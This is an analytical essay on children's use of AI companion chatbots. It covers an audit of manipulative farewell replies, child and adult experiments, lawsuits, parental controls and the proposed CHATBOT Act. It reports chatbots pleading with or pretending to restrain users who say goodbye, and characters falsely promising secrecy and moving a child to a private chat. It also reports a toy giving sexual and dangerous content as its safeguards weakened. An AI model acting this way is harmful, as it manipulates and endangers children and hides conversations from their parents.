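The researchers tested six popular apps to see what they do with that chance. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character, and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of its members judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The last column of the table applies each app's rate of manipulative replies to a child who says goodbye once a night.

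| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Number in a year of nightly goodbyes |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | 215 |
| Talkie | 57.0% | 208 |
| Replika | 31.0% | 113 |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | 97 |
| Chai | 13.5% | 49 |
| Flourish | 0% | 0 |

The average across the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the character would suffer if abandoned, or hinted at something the user would miss out on. About 13% of the manipulative replies described some form of restraint, such as the character grabbing the user's arm.

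Software wrote the user's side of what the paper's abstract calls "real farewells", and the researchers did not test how the apps treat children. The audit also can't show that the companies planned the replies. Users write many of the characters on Character.AI, and a model trained on romantic fiction may produce clingy goodbyes without instructions. Still, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a company can avoid such replies.

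In a follow-up experiment, such replies kept adults talking. 1,161 people, with an average age of 42, chatted for 15 minutes with a character called Jessie and then said goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds. People stayed 63 seconds when the reply pretended to restrain them and 42 seconds when it was a needy plea.

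People kept chatting out of curiosity after the hook and out of anger after the other tactics, not because they were enjoying themselves. In 75% of the 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. In 43%, the person answered politely, as if it would be rude to just go. Users were least likely to object to the hook, even though it held them longest. Only 4% of those who kept chatting after it reacted negatively, compared with 33% after pretend restraint.

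The abstract's figure of up to 14 times more engagement must refer to messages, and it amounts to only about three extra ones. A minute and a half does little harm in itself. It matters more if it happens every night at bedtime, or if a child learns that leaving hurts a friend. The experiment can't show how often either happens, because its participants were adults who had talked to Jessie for 15 minutes.

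### An experiment with children and their parents

Kim and colleagues recruited 284 US children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and had them read two short conversations in which a student complains that classmates ignored her ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot used a relational style, saying "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the other, it was kind but "transparent", mentioning that AI has no feelings and describing what students generally experience. Both versions encouraged the student to talk to the group again.

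| | Relational chatbot | Transparent chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Children's rating: seems human (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Children's rating: trust (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Children's rating: emotional closeness (1–5) | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Children's rating: helpfulness (1–5) | 4.29 | 3.88 |
| Children who preferred it | 66.8% | 13.8% |
| Parents who preferred it for their child | 53.4% | 28.8% |

The researchers conclude that children found both styles similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. But that difference was larger than the statistically significant difference in trust, so children may well find a transparent style less helpful. The preference figures leave out 31 children who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure. Counting them lowers the share who preferred the relational style to about 60%.

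Parents reported weaker family relationships for children who preferred the relational chatbot than for those who preferred the transparent one, by about half a standard deviation. The children also reported more stress and anxiety, though their parents did not report significantly more depression. These comparisons are rough because only about 35 children preferred the transparent chatbot. They also can't show whether loneliness draws children to a warm chatbot or something else explains both.

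A more basic limit of the experiment is that the children read someone else's conversation for a few minutes instead of chatting themselves. The student's lines also differed slightly between versions ("Today was awful" in one, "Today wasn't good" in the other), which may have affected the ratings.

The parents' answers matter most for consent. Parents were more cautious than their children, but more than half chose the style that made children feel closer to the chatbot. Many parents may like the relationship-forming designs that lawmakers might expect them to screen out.

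### Loneliness and persuasion in adults

The larger trials on loneliness recruited adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning each person to a text, neutral-voice or engaging-voice version of ChatGPT and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

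People who spent more time with the chatbot did somewhat worse on all four measures. But participants chose how long to chat, so lonelier people may have chatted more. The trial also couldn't compare users with non-users because every group used a chatbot, as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out.

That second study did include such a comparison. It assigned 183 people either to talk with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social lives. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. The participants used the chatbot very little, and a teenager who talks to a character for two hours every night is in a very different situation.

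AI has become very good at persuasion when it argues openly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Slow, hidden persuasion had much less effect in an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), they tested a chatbot that covertly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It moved opinion by about one percentage point after eight weeks, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

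Neither experiment was about children. The second is mildly reassuring for parents who fear that a chatbot will quietly change a child's politics, but less so for those who worry about what a child thinks of herself. A 13-year-old probably has firmer evidence about her friends than about tax policy, but she is also far more likely to talk about them every night with a character she trusts.

### Evidence that chatbots help

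Some studies have found benefits. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which talking to an AI companion made people less lonely, apparently because they felt heard. The MIT and OpenAI researchers also cite evidence of short-term relief from loneliness and of a role in preventing suicide.

The best-known clinical trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use it for four weeks or to wait. Among users with depression symptoms, those symptoms fell by about half, a much larger improvement than in the waiting group. Specialists had written the training material, and staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary. The result therefore supports supervised treatment, but it is weak evidence about the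 effects of a romantic character on a phone.

Many young people already use general chatbots this way. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, Congress's audit agency. In an early 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, 93% of the young people who had sought such advice called it at least somewhat helpful. That finding deserves serious attention, but it measures whether users approved of the advice, and they would also approve of a flattering chatbot.

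The value of a chatbot depends on what the child would have otherwise. A chatbot available at eleven at night may be a poor substitute for a good counselor, but many children have no counselor, and some can't talk safely at home. Their alternative may be a search engine or nobody. A rule that keeps every minor from having emotional conversations with AI would remove the help it gives these children along with the harm.

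### Tests with children's accounts, and toys for the youngest

In 2025, the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative had adults talk to 50 Character.AI characters for 50 hours from accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The testers were trying to elicit such interactions, so an ordinary child would probably encounter fewer, but a lonely or curious child might steer conversations in similar directions. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats later that year.

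In another test, a researcher posing as a 12-year-old chatted with a character called Kai, who gave his age as 21. Kai said that "no one can see us", according to Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. When the app filtered one of his messages during a sexual exchange, he suggested switching to a private chat, although nobody else was in the conversation. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist, which told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Such promises are false, since the company stores the conversation, and they give a child a reason not to tell a parent.

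Teen versions of general assistants have had problems too. *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026) describes an October test in which ChatGPT did not alert parents to unsafe conversations in time.

The youngest children meet AI through toys. The consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested several for its 2025 report *Trouble in Toyland*. FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma told testers where to find knives and matches, and discussed sexual practices in detail. Its safeguards weakened as conversations went on. Some toys also acted dismayed when the tester had to leave, much like the companion apps. FoloToy temporarily took Kumma off the market, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models.

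A toy has several advantages over an app in winning a small child's trust. A four-year-old can talk to it before she can read a warning, and she may sleep with it. She already gives her ordinary bear a personality, and an AI toy can also answer her. Telling children plainly that a machine isn't a person seems to help somewhat. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such statements reduced trust and closeness, even among young children. PIRG's tests show what a toy might say to a child, but they don't show how a year of using it would affect her.

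### The Garcia and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had used Character.AI for about ten months and had become deeply involved with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem like real people, and that the chatbot had drawn her son into a sexual and romantic relationship and urged him to "come home" to it just before he died. According to her complaint, his parents saw him withdraw and took him to a therapist, but did not know about the relationship.

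Character Technologies expressed sympathy, contested the claims and argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Google said it had not built or run the app. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined at that stage to treat the output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle the Garcia suit and several others, so no court has decided whether the chatbot caused his death. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, describes his breakdown as closely tied to the relationship, but this doesn't establish that the relationship caused it.

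Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, saying he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and gradually began to confide in it. They alleged that it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from turning to his family and offered to help with a suicide note. They blamed ChatGPT's design, including its memory and its agreeable, humanlike manner.

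OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. In its formal answer in November 2025, it said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that he had been at risk for years before he used it. It also pointed out that its terms forbade anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission. OpenAI had not checked whether he had permission. A company can therefore use a consent rule that exists only in its terms to defend itself in court, even if the rule did not protect the child. It is unclear how far the case has advanced since then.

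Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company separately that same week, in complaints that share large passages. These are also allegations. Even if all of them are true, they can't show how common such harm is, because people don't sue over conversations that went well.

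### What the FTC asked the companies

Regulators could get better evidence than lawsuits provide, because the companies hold the conversations. When the FTC opened its inquiry in September 2025, it observed that chatbots are generally designed to communicate "like a friend or confidant", which may lead children to trust them. Besides the questions about testing, characters and revenue already described, it asked the seven companies:

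- how they process what users write and generate replies;
- what they do to reduce harm to children;
- what they tell users and parents about risks, features and the intended audience;
- how they enforce their own age limits;
- how they use or share what they learn from conversations.

A parent would need much the same information to give informed consent. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, nearly 15 months later. Its October 2026 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI are part of a different investigation, into safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

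### Where consent and these risks don't match

COPPA's consent requirement covers only data, but the harms alleged in the Garcia and Raine cases came from the chatbots' replies. If Character.AI had deleted Sewell Setzer's transcripts every day, that would have protected his privacy without changing what the character said to him.

Some risks grow after a parent has said yes. Suppose a careful mother tries a companion for 20 minutes before approving it. At that point it has no notes about her daughter and no shared history to appeal to. She might notice a clingy goodbye, since those appeared after only four exchanges in the audit, but she is much less likely to see what happens in a very long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange goes on, and PIRG saw the same problem with Kumma. The mother is therefore testing the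 product when it is probably safest. If the company asked for her consent again later, she would be deciding about a companion her daughter was already attached to.

The average effect of AI companions is a poor guide to how one will affect a particular child. Imagine that 100 children use a companion for a year, and that 20 become less lonely, 75 are unaffected and five withdraw from their friends. A study might correctly report a small average benefit, but a father needs to know whether his son is one of the five, and even the son may not know. If the pattern that Kim and colleagues found holds, the children most drawn to a warm chatbot are often those with weaker family relationships. Consent would then depend most on parents' knowledge of their children in the families where parents and children are least close.

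An update can make a character more flattering, but it can also remove something a user relies on. When Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reacted with something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. The company had good reasons to remove it, and any company that finds its characters are harming children should change them quickly. But a child whose AI companion suddenly becomes colder has no way to understand why, and her parent did not agree to the risk of either kind of update.

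Even the company behind an app can change. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and told users it hoped to find a buyer and would otherwise close the platform (*An Update on Character.ai* (2026)). On December 2 it named a new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, as the winning bidder for the app and its AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The deal includes 21 million user accounts and $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). State attorneys general say that 2.1 million of those accounts belong to minors.

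Forty-two attorneys general have objected, arguing that Character.AI promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026). The court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026), and a hearing is due in December. A parent who trusted Character.AI's promises could not have foreseen this buyer, which did not exist until November 13.

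Finally, a consent system depends on someone noticing when things go badly and withdrawing consent. With most products, the child helps by getting bored with a dull game or complaining about a tutor who shouts. A companion that pleads with her to stay whenever she says goodbye, agrees with her complaints about her parents and promises secrecy may make her less likely to lose interest or complain. Her parent might then see a contented child who no longer asks to go out. Nobody has measured how often this happens to minors, but a consent system that relies on the child's objections would be slow to detect it.

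### The comparison with coaches, clubs and therapists

Parents already agree to relationships whose results they can't predict. A mother who signs her son up for swimming doesn't know whether the coach will become the most important adult in his life or make him hate the sport. A child in therapy may grow attached to the therapist and tell her things his parents never hear. People still treat the parents' permission as meaningful, even though the parents couldn't foresee these outcomes. If uncertainty alone made consent invalid, parents could hardly consent to anything, including school.

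This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban AI companions simply because their effects are uncertain. It also fits *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), which favors transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards over blanket bans that would cut children off from useful tools. The comparison holds fairly well for a product that has a limited purpose and stable behavior, and whose maker has tested it with children. For example, a supervised wellness program that a family tries for eight weeks is much like a course of counseling.

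The comparison with a coach or therapist holds less well for an open-ended companion. A coach has limited hours and other swimmers to train, while a companion character is available all night. Other children and adults see how the coach behaves and talk to one another, but nobody else sees a child's conversations with the character. A parent can also meet the coach, ask other families about him and expect him to behave much the same way next month. A therapist works under professional rules, must break confidentiality if a child is in serious danger, and is supposed to help the child reach the point of no longer needing therapy. A company that earns its money from subscriptions or advertising has little reason to want a child to stop needing its companion.

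Parents also never had to rely on their own judgment alone when they chose a coach. When a mother signs a swimming club's form, the law and the club's rules already forbid the coach to start a romance with her son or tell him to keep secrets from her, so she only has to decide whether her son would enjoy swimming.

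## Supervising a child's use after consent

A mother who lets her son use a chatbot depends on the company's controls to monitor his use or end it. If she signed him up for swimming, she could watch from the side of the pool and take him out of the club if things went badly. A chatbot's risks can also grow over months of use, so the permission she gave on the first day soon applies to a relationship she has not observed.

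Two of the lawsuits against chatbot companies are partly about whether the companies gave parents the tools and information they needed to supervise their children's use. According to Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, the complaint over 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide in November 2023, less than three months after opening her account, alleges that Character.AI gave parents no means of oversight. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm as he wrote them, some with over 90% confidence, and never alerted them.

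### What companies let parents see and change

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. As the company described them at launch, a parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation, and the teenager has to agree. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off memory, voice and image generation, but can't read the conversations. If the system detects signs of serious danger, trained reviewers look at the conversation and may alert the parent. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI then tells the parent.

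This gives teenagers a good deal of privacy but depends on their cooperation. A Washington Post columnist who tried the controls that autumn got around them in minutes by logging out and opening a new account. In the October 2026 test of ChatGPT's teen mode, the alerts also failed to reach parents in time.

It is hard to make alerts to parents both fast and accurate. Suppose 10,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 100 of them are in serious danger in a given month. A detector that catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces 179 cases, 99 of them false alarms. Reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but checking each case delays the alerts. If the company skips the review, more than half of its messages to parents will be wrong, and some parents will stop opening them.

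Other companies give parents different controls. Google gives parents firmer control, since a supervised minor needs a parent's approval to end supervision, but in November 2026 parents could still only turn Gemini on or off. Meta bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to Ambrose. Before Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors, it let teenagers send a parent a weekly email listing their hours and most-used characters, but not their conversations. A parent could at least use the email to decide what to ask about.

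Few families may use these tools. The best-known figures are old and come from social media. In January 2024 Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a Senate committee that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. The Washington Post reported the same month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022. Both tools were fairly new, and uptake may have grown since. But if only 2% of teenagers link their accounts, even an alert system that never misses a case will reach the parents of only one in 50 teenagers in danger. Those are probably not the families that need alerts most, because teenagers who agree to link accounts are likely to be on decent terms with their parents already.

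### What the CHATBOT Act would require

Congress is considering whether to make such controls compulsory. Senators Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act, or CHATBOT Act, on April 28, 2026. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee amended it and sent it to the full Senate. *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (Casper, 2026) reports that no objection was recorded. The House had already passed its own child-safety package by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) describes the Senate bills' prospects in the House as uncertain. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 must be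 reintroduced.

The April text of the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) treats children and teenagers differently. A company that knows a user is under 13 must require a family account, through which a parent controls the settings and can read the conversations. For a user aged 13 to 17, the company must notify a parent and get verifiable consent before the teenager creates an account. It must also offer the parent a family account, but the parent can decline it and still consent.

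Through a family account, a parent could:

- limit the time the child spends with the chatbot;
- turn off notifications, purchases, and rewards for frequent use;
- stop the chatbot from sending messages the child hasn't prompted;
- choose how often a label reminds the child that the chatbot is not a person;
- limit how long the chatbot may use what the child tells it;
- read a full record of the child's conversations, with tools to analyze it "at scale";
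- get an alert when the child tries to get around a control.

All of these would start at the most protective setting. The table compares the three kinds of account. Its last row comes from Cruz's description of the committee's version in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, and the other rows come from the April text.

| | Under 13, family account | Teen with a family account | Teen with consent only |
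|---|---|---|---|
| Time limits, notifications, rewards | Strictest at first; parent can change them | Strictest at first; parent can change them | Strictest, and fixed |
| Limit on the chatbot's memory | Strictest at first; parent can change it | Strictest at first; parent can change it | None |
| Parent can read conversations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Response if the user is suicidal | Crisis resources and notice to parents | Crisis resources and notice to parents | Crisis resources |

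The last column has some odd results. If a father consented to his 17-year-old daughter's account and wanted to raise her time limit during exams, he would have to open a family account, which would also give him access to everything she writes. A 13-year-old without a family account would get no notifications from a companion app, but the character could remember everything she had ever told it, because the fixed settings do not cover memory.

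The Youth AI Privacy Act, which the committee also approved that day, would fill that gap. Casper reports that it would stop chatbots from using a minor's personal information after 30 days unless a parent gave verifiable consent to a longer period. Cruz argued for letting parents choose, since a chatbot that teaches a language is more useful if it remembers past lessons. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory was a risk to children. Both points seem right, and a company could address both by letting a chatbot remember a child's language lessons for a year but what the child says about family quarrels for only a day.

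"Most protective" is also vague. The most protective time limit is presumably zero minutes, which can't be what the sponsors intend. For memory, the company would choose which options to offer and start the child on the strictest one. If the shortest retention period it offered was six months, that would be the default.

Limiting the chatbot's memory would not delete the conversations either. The chatbot would have to stop using what a child told it, but the company would still have to show the parent a full record. If a girl told the chatbot she had cried about a friend, it could not draw on that later, but her mother could read the conversation and the company would still have it on file.

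### Which chatbots and which users the bill would miss

The bill exempts chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as customer service or technical help, and educational products that mainly provide instruction. A tutor like Khanmigo would probably be exempt, but the bill would cover ChatGPT even if a child used it only for fractions. The educational exemption includes products for building "any knowledge, skill, or craft", so a companion app could try to qualify by advertising itself as conversation practice, which many children already use AI for.

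In April the bill applied only to services whose primary function was to provide a chatbot, which might have exempted Instagram's AI characters. Revisions later dropped that limit, according to CCIA (2026), the trade association that had fought the app store laws. CCIA objected that the bill could now cover assistants that are a minor feature of a larger platform, and it asked Congress to regulate only systems designed and marketed for lasting social or emotional relationships. That change would suit many of CCIA's members, but it would also exclude the general assistants that most children use, including ChatGPT, in which Adam Raine confided.

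A company would owe these duties if it knew that a user was a minor, or if a reasonable person in its position would have known. This standard is broader than COPPA's actual-knowledge standard. The bill states that it does not require companies to check users' ages or collect new age information. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that age verification would still become a condition of access, and CCIA agrees that companies could not safely do without it.

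The critics are probably right about large companies, whose lawyers will not want to argue in court about what a reasonable person would have noticed. Ambrose instead proposes a setting on the phone or computer that lets a parent mark the user as a child, so that chatbot companies don't each have to work out whether the user is a child. This is sensible for parents who would use it, but it doesn't help children whose parents never open the settings.

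When the law took effect, a year after enactment, companies would have to close every account they knew belonged to a child without a family account or a teenager without a parent's consent. Users misidentified as belonging to either group could lose their accounts. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the advocacy group that ran the survey on AI in schools, pointed out in a letter to the committee that the bill gives misidentified users no way to contest the decision. CADE's *Center for Democracy & Technology urges Senators to rethink approach* (2026) summarizes the letter.

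The bill's consent step uses COPPA's methods, despite their weaknesses with teenagers. Parents would not have to show government identification, and a company would comply by meeting COPPA's standard of reasonable efforts. A 16-year-old could probably get through by giving an older friend's phone number. He might not need to, because the consent requirement applies when a teenager creates an account, and some chatbots answer questions without one.

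### Parental authority and a single model of supervision

The CHATBOT Act's sponsors say it would put parents, "not Big Tech", in charge of how minors use chatbots. Their case is strongest on information, because a company knows how many hours a child spends with a character and at what time of night, and currently decides how much of this to tell the parents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists an unusually broad group of supporters, including the American Federation of Teachers and the American Counseling Association alongside the America First Policy Institute and Concerned Women for America.

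Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calls the bill flawed but thinks it rightly lets parents adjust a chatbot to the child. Families and children differ, and a reward that keeps one boy practicing Spanish may keep another up until two in the morning. She wants companies to offer time limits, restrictions on flattery and controls over rewards, and parents to decide which to use. She opposes lawmakers setting the time limits.

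The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, starts from the same differences between families but reaches the opposite conclusion about the bill. In a letter to the committee, *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), EFF objects that Congress would make every company build one monitoring system for 8-year-olds and 17-year-olds alike. EFF argues that parents who want to read their children's conversations should be free to choose a product that allows it, but that the law should not require every product to offer it. It adds that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book or search Google, and should not need it to ask an AI assistant the same question.

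The comparison with a library works well for a question about photosynthesis but badly for a companion, which can learn what frightens a child and bring it up the next evening. The bill doesn't distinguish between these uses, so a teenager would need the same permission for both. EFF also lists Gemini among the chatbots closed to children under 13, but Google opened it to them in 2025 through accounts supervised by parents.

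EFF's argument about choice is weaker than it looks. A mother can hardly choose a product with good controls if her son's friends all use one without them, and the companies had years to offer such controls voluntarily. She would be better off if every company had to offer time limits and emergency alerts. The case for requiring full transcripts is much less clear.

### Reading a teenager's conversations

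A full record is of limited use to a parent because it takes so long to read. If a boy and a character exchange 100 messages a day, they produce 36,500 in a year, and his mother would need about 51 hours to read them at five seconds each. This is presumably why the bill requires tools that can analyze large numbers of conversations. In practice, another AI system would process the boy's messages and report to his mother what it classified as important.

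EFF warns that a permanent archive of teenagers' conversations would also attract hackers, identity thieves and lawyers in civil suits. The April text sets no retention period, so "permanent" slightly overstates the requirement. But a company that must be able to produce a "full record" has good reason to keep every conversation.

One provision covers conversations from before the law took effect. When companies closed teenagers' accounts on that day, they would have to delete the data, but for 90 days the user or a parent could request a copy. (CCIA calls these duties contradictory, although the April text makes the deletion subject to the right to a copy.) A father could refuse consent and then request everything his daughter had typed over the past two years, when she had no reason to expect he would see it.

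For most teenagers, the harm from parents reading their chats would be embarrassment and perhaps some loss of trust. A teenager who knows that her parents can read everything may also stop asking about sex, drugs or her own unhappiness, or ask on a product they don't know about. Her parents would then see her conversations about homework but not the ones about these subjects.

Some teenagers need protection from the parent who supervises them. A 15-year-old whose father hits her might ask a general assistant whether that counts as abuse and whom she could tell. If she has a family account, he can read the question. If she turns off a control to hide it, the company alerts him. If she writes that she wants to die, the committee's version would have the company notify her parents, and Cruz's description of it mentions no exception for a child whose parent is the cause. Her father could also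 withdraw his consent and close the account. A gay teenager whose parents would throw him out if they knew faces much the same problem, though he has reported nothing that the law treats as abuse.

Even ChatGPT's milder arrangement can go wrong for such a teenager, since OpenAI tells the parent when the accounts are unlinked. Any system that sends information to a parent needs a rule for these cases. The simplest is to have a trained person, rather than software, decide who should get an alert when the conversation suggests that a parent is hurting the child. That person could contact a child protection service or another adult instead of the parent. Ambrose proposes that Congress require AI companions in roles like those of teachers, therapists or nurses to report abuse, as people in those jobs must. That would give the girl another way to get help. It would also produce false reports, because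 a chatbot often can't distinguish a confession from a short story, and a visit from child protection officers is serious for a family that has done nothing wrong.

What parents can see should also change with age. Full access seems reasonable for a nine-year-old, who expects her parents to look over her shoulder. At 14, the hours of use, the characters' names and the general topics would tell a parent most of what she needs to start a conversation. At 17, emergency alerts and time limits the teenager has agreed to are probably enough. Many US states already let teenagers get some counseling without a parent's permission, on the theory that some would otherwise get none. At every age, the child should know exactly what her parents can see, so that she can choose to take her most private questions to a school counselor instead of the AI.

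### Ending a year-long companion account

Consent is ongoing because a parent can withdraw it, and with an AI companion, that right is the hardest part of consent to use well. Suppose Theo, who is 14, has talked for a year to a character called Wren, lately for about two hours a night. His mother consented when he signed up but did not open a family account. Now his grades are falling, he has stopped seeing his friends, and she decides to withdraw her consent.

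Under the April text of the CHATBOT Act, the company would have to "suspend, delete, or otherwise disable" Theo's account, but it could choose which. Many companies would probably prefer suspension, because it costs the least and leaves open the chance that he will return. The bill would not give his mother a right to have his data deleted. Its duty to delete data covers accounts that companies close when the law takes effect, not those that a parent ends later. COPPA's right to deletion would not apply either, because Theo is over 12, though his mother might have such a right under a state privacy law.

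Closing the account could therefore leave nearly everything in place:

| What the company holds | If it only suspends the account | What a proper deletion would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of Theo's chats | It keeps them | Erasing them after he has had time to save a copy |
| Wren's notes about him | It keeps them, ready for his return | Erasing them on the day the account ends |
| Copies held by suppliers, such as the company that runs the model | They stay where they are | Telling each supplier to delete and getting confirmation |
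| A model trained on his messages | It doesn't change | Keeping his messages out of future training, since removing their traces is difficult |

If the company later went bankrupt, as Character.AI has, buyers might bid for what Theo had confided over a year along with its other assets. Theo could also reactivate the account after turning 18 and find Wren and her notes still there.

Theo would feel as though a friend had suddenly disappeared. Some Replika users grieved even over a change in their companions' behavior. Theo may blame his mother. He may also open a new account without her knowledge, using a false birth year on an app with fewer safeguards.

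She should end it immediately anyway if Wren has been sexual with Theo or has encouraged him to hurt himself, because another three weeks would be worse for him than the shock of losing Wren. Someone should then stay close to him for the first few days, and a counselor should know what has happened.

Otherwise, a gradual ending seems kinder and more likely to last. Theo's mother would tell him first, explain why, and let him help decide on the pace. They might cut his use from two hours a night to one in the first week, to 30 minutes in the second and 15 in the third, and then stop. The first cut alone frees seven hours a week, and the plan will probably fail if nothing fills them. This schedule is an untested illustration. A drawback of going slowly is that it gives Theo three more weeks to spend with the character and to argue.

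His mother would need the company's help even for this plan. Under the CHATBOT Act, Theo's time limit would be fixed at the strictest setting unless she opened a family account, which would also give her access to a year of his private conversations in the week when he trusts her least. A separate time control would let her set the pace without access to the transcripts.

The company would also need to give Wren an ending mode, because a character that answered every goodbye with a plea to stay, as many companion apps do, would undo the plan. In this mode, Wren should send no unprompted messages, start no new storylines, and answer questions about the end date honestly. She should not suggest that she will suffer or criticize Theo's mother. On the last day, Theo should be able to save his conversations, and his mother should get a copy only if he agrees. The company should then delete the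 rest, confirm the deletion in writing, and never email him an invitation to come back.

The April text requires none of this. The Government Accountability Office would have to report on how many families adopt family accounts and how well each control works, but not until two years after the law takes effect, when Theo would be at least 17.

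## Limits that a parent's consent cannot waive

In studies that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports, researchers can't enroll a child if the study's risk exceeds a certain level, even if the parents agree. Most chatbot companies have never faced this restriction, but it offers a way to think about which chatbots a parent should be able to approve. Several states have now passed laws that limit chatbots directly.

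### How much risk a parent may accept in research

According to HHS's *Children*, a committee called an institutional review board must decide which of four categories a study belongs to before the study begins. "Minimal risk" means roughly the risk of everyday life or a routine check-up.

| Type of study | What the board must find | Who must normally agree |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | The risk is no more than minimal | One parent, and the child if able |
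| Higher risk, with a possible direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as the alternatives offer | One parent, and the child if able |
| Higher risk, with no direct benefit to the child | The risk is only slightly above minimal, the experience resembles what the child already goes through, and the study should yield vital knowledge about the child's condition | Both parents, and the child if able |
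| Anything else | The board can't approve it, but HHS can after consulting experts and the public, if the study addresses a serious problem for children | Both parents, and the child if able |

The child's own agreement is called assent. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, the child has to say yes, and failing to object doesn't count. A board can waive assent if the children are too young to consult, or if the study offers an important treatment that they can't get elsewhere. It can also waive the parents' permission if requiring it wouldn't protect the child, as in a study of neglected or abused children, but the children must then be protected in another way. COPPA has no counterpart to assent.

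An AI tutor that teaches only fractions and doesn't store personal remarks would probably count as minimal risk, so one parent and the child could agree to it. A general assistant fits the second category better, because it can help with schoolwork but the child can also confide in it. A board would reject an assistant with role-play or a long memory if a safer version without them would help the child just as much.

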